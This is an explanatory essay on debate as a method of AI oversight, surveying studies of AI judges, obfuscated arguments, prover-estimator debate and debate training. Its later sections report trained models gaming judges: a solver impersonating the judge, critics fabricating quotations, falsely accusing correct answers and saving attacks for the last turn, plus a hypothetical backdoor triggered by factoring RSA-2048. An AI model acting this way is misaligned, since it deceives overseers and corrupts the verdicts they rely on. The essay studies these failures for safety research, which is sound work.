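(1/K) · e(1 − e) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

K is the number of judges, e is how often each one errs, and ρ is how closely their errors are correlated. Adding judges steadily shrinks the variance when ρ is 0, but this benefit disappears as ρ approaches 1. The best three-model jury in the study was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

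Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges weaker than the debaters. Some had no instructions about what to believe, and others were prompted to hold a true or false belief about the topic. The table shows the accuracy of three of these judges before and after the debate.

| AI judge | No belief given | False belief given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
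| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Without a prompted belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Two of the three judges assigned false beliefs became more wrong after reading a debate in which one side defended the truth. However, their instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. Some of them may have been playing the assigned role rather than failing to understand the argument.

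Increasing the size of AI juries from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and discussion created a new problem when all the judges were copies of one model. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern was reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In those mixed panels, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diversity may help, but the experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas.

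### Errors that debaters can look for

These averages may make the judges look better than they are. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, so the debaters couldn't look for claims that people tend to get wrong. In the debate tree Shah described, the attacker chooses which subclaim the judge will examine. An attacker trying to defeat a true claim should choose the subclaim the judge is most likely to get wrong, even if that subclaim is sound.

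In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision and call for more cognitive and social science to address them. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for a solution in the rules of debate instead. Repeated questioning can average out a judge's random mistakes, but not systematic ones.

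Under the proposed rule, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark up to a small share, ε, of all questions and replace the human's answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when her argument would survive errors in any set of questions of that size. Judges can therefore get some questions wrong, and nobody has to know in advance which ones.

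The rule may be too strict. A commenter pointed out that if only a tiny share of all questions are relevant to a dispute, Bob could rewrite every answer that matters and defeat a true claim. ε is also hard to set without correct answers to compare the judges with. UK AISI suggested using larger teams of experts to check some answers, or raising ε until it starts to block useful work and then lowering it a little, though it admitted the second option "isn't amazing".

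Deciding which questions to count when measuring a judge's accuracy is also difficult. If a judge is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, debaters trained to win could learn to steer almost every debate towards that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge, but they still have to assume that people answer enough of those questions correctly.

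## Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Hobbhahn's sixth assumption was that the AI is not deceptive, but he expected a debater to say false things whenever they work better than true ones. He asked readers to imagine a professor of theoretical physics who understands how they think and knows far more physics than they do. The professor could probably convince them of a claim about physics whether or not it was true. Deception is hard to tell apart from an honest mistake, and he thought a very powerful AI would almost surely attempt it.

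Shah answered that the professor is a consultant rather than a debater, because nobody with the same knowledge is there to object. Debate doesn't assume that the debaters are honest. Shah agreed that a debater who could win by deceiving probably would, but asked why anyone should expect deception to work against an equally intelligent opponent.

### The flawed theory of physics

Hobbhahn then offered a better example. Suppose the accepted theory of physics is fundamentally wrong, and both debaters know this. The honest debater has to argue that the theory is wrong and establish a new one. The dishonest debater can argue within the accepted theory and will sound much more plausible. Honesty is the better strategy only if the judge listens long enough to understand the new theory. Shah agreed that in this example a short debate favors deception.

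Hobbhahn changed his mind anyway, because he decided he had been asking too much of the honest side by expecting it to present the new theory in one step. It can keep pointing out inconsistencies in the accepted theory and introduce the replacement slowly. A debater in 1880 who knew general relativity could have started with the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer could confirm this without hearing about curved space. But some astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, and the honest debater would have had to answer them next, so the honest side still needs time, although less of it.

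Shah worried about a different kind of deception, in which an AI system searches for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and misbehaves only if it finds them. Until then, the opposing debater has nothing to point out. Shah suggested that giving the debaters access to each other's internal workings could solve this in theory.

Shah found the claim they settled on, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, far more plausible than assuming an honest AI. But the claim has two parts, which their exchange mostly didn't separate. A false answer has to lose when the opponent attacks it, and a true answer has to survive a false objection. Hobbhahn's reason for changing his mind helps only with false answers. If an honest critic only has to point to a flaw, so does a dishonest one, and claiming that a true answer has a flaw may take much less time than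 showing that it doesn't.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Refuting an argument also requires finding the error in it. In *Debate update*, published in 2020, before Hobbhahn's post, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, whose fatal error was very hard to locate.

Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob has to challenge the false one, but he can't tell which it is without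 factoring the number, which is far too hard. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in a million.

The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it and another who says it contains an error but can't say where. Checking a random step hardly helps, because the step will always be right in the correct argument and almost always right in the flawed one.

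Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime example to defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about the physics debates, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every problem they had been studying. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. Defending both in the same way gives four claims, and ten levels give 1,024, with only one false claim each time. An expert may sense that something is wrong, but only from having worked through many similar problems, and that experience is hard to explain to a judge.

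They concluded that debate could verify an argument that was either small enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it had many flaws.

### Estimates instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
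2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In the prime example, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, while saying that one of the ten must contain one. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing:

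0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find estimates that she can't profitably correct. The computation he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small. If it does, false arguments lose on average even when neither debater can find the flaw.

True answers need a further condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Overturning ten of the 40, or a quarter, would erase the majority, so ε is 1/4 and ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could be enough to invalidate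 it.

If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, Bob can defeat that answer by giving slightly low estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because nothing in the game distinguishes such an argument from an obfuscated one. UK AISI's safety case sketch makes the same tradeoff. On questions without a stable argument, the game returns no answer, which is less useful but doesn't endorse a falsehood. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability differently and contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected.

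A correct theorem about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions, and the models barely learned. Bob's estimates didn't become reliably more accurate, Alice's strategy hardly changed, and her subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. The AI model that judged the final subclaims also gave noisy verdicts.

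Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that the problem isn't just scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models had between one and eight billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and a sample transcript shows Bob giving estimates near 50% even though he had the passage. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say that their results don't refute the protocol.

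### Early attempts to improve the debaters

Work on ordinary debate had started with an easier task, questions about a story the judge couldn't read. In Anthropic's autumn 2023 debate update, Ansh Radhakrishnan described training versions of Claude 2 to debate and to judge. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the judge was learning from the correct answers, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between its accuracy and the debaters' skill. The debaters also never saw each other's arguments, so they couldn't refute them.

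In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that the judge found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this trend was less clear for debaters at the level of GPT-4. They also point out that Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

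Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, trained a Llama 3 model by having it debate copies of itself, which raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. They also tested whether refutation was what helped the judges. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after reading one consultant. When judges read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, accuracy was 75%. Debates with one round, which had no rebuttals, did as well as debates with two. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing judges both sides, which gives little support to the idea that debaters win by exposing lies.

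### What training did to false answers

The debaters in all three projects had to argue for assigned answers, so training couldn't teach them to choose true ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), including Shah, did not assign answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on scores given by another AI model. It is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without doing the intended task better.

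The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and never received any training. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it. They compared three sources of reward:

- **RLAIF:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
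- **Debate:** Bob, played by the same model, criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides. Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts that go her way, and Bob's is the rest.
- **True labels:** A program compares Alice's answer with the correct one.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true labels. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between RLAIF and true labels:

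(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

That difference is only about two points, and a more important one appeared later in training. With RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without true labels couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

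Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. She did this in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't learn these tricks when Bob was there to criticise her, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

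This is the best evidence so far that a trained opponent can refute false answers. The evidence doesn't extend to obfuscated arguments, because the judge could read each solution in full and a critic could often point to a specific skipped step.

Kenton and colleagues also tested deception directly by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached roughly its usual peak. But this also happened under RLAIF, so it doesn't show that Bob was necessary. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to override than deception that a model has learned.

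The evidence is less clear on whether the critic needs training too. In early DeepMind runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than RLAIF. An untrained critic did help in a study by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), who imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques produced no further significant gain.

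The two results may be compatible. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already produces, while training can teach the model new tactics, such as impersonating the judge, that an untrained critic may not handle. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main analysis, and say they could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

### What training did to true answers

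Bob's reward depends on Alice losing, even when she is right. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Alice could already solve nearly two thirds of the problems before training, so Bob must have been defeating many correct answers. This is judge hacking, which means winning the verdict through something other than being right. It worked here because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default.

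They prevented it by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but Bob still learned to attack correct solutions. One version of his instructions told him to confirm that Alice was right when he found no important flaw. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because conceding reduced his reward.

The 150-word limit on critics is relevant to Hobbhahn's flawed-physics example, though this is an inference that Kenton and colleagues don't draw. The limit effectively stops the debate early. This protects true answers from a critic that wins by writing more, but an honest critic trying to undermine an accepted theory of physics might run out of space. An error in a competition maths problem is usually much quicker to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

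Letting the other side reply may work better than giving the critic more words. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge became more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the normal judge and no reply. Replies made no difference with the normal judge. The result is some evidence that later rounds can matter, which the experiments with untrained debaters had not shown. However, Alice's replies were not good examples of honest argument, because they relied increasingly on capital letters and accusations.

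Who speaks last may matter as well. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), one version of the debate let the critic answer the proposer's rebuttal. The critic learned to say first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Even so, the proposer's accuracy rose, and with the weaker of two judges it ended higher than that of a proposer trained without a critic. Training rewards correct answers as long as they win more often than wrong ones, even if they lose some debates. But each setup was run only once, and a judge that rejects correct answers is little use to anyone relying on its verdicts.

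Kenton and colleagues suggest one reason judging got worse in Wells and colleagues' experiment but not in their own. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model had largely mastered before training, and limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. Their word limits on critiques probably helped too.

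In a final test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true labels to train Bob. When they rewarded him for saying whether her answer was correct, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. Hobbhahn's honest physicist has the same difficulty in convincing the judge that the accepted theory is wrong, even though both debaters already know it is.
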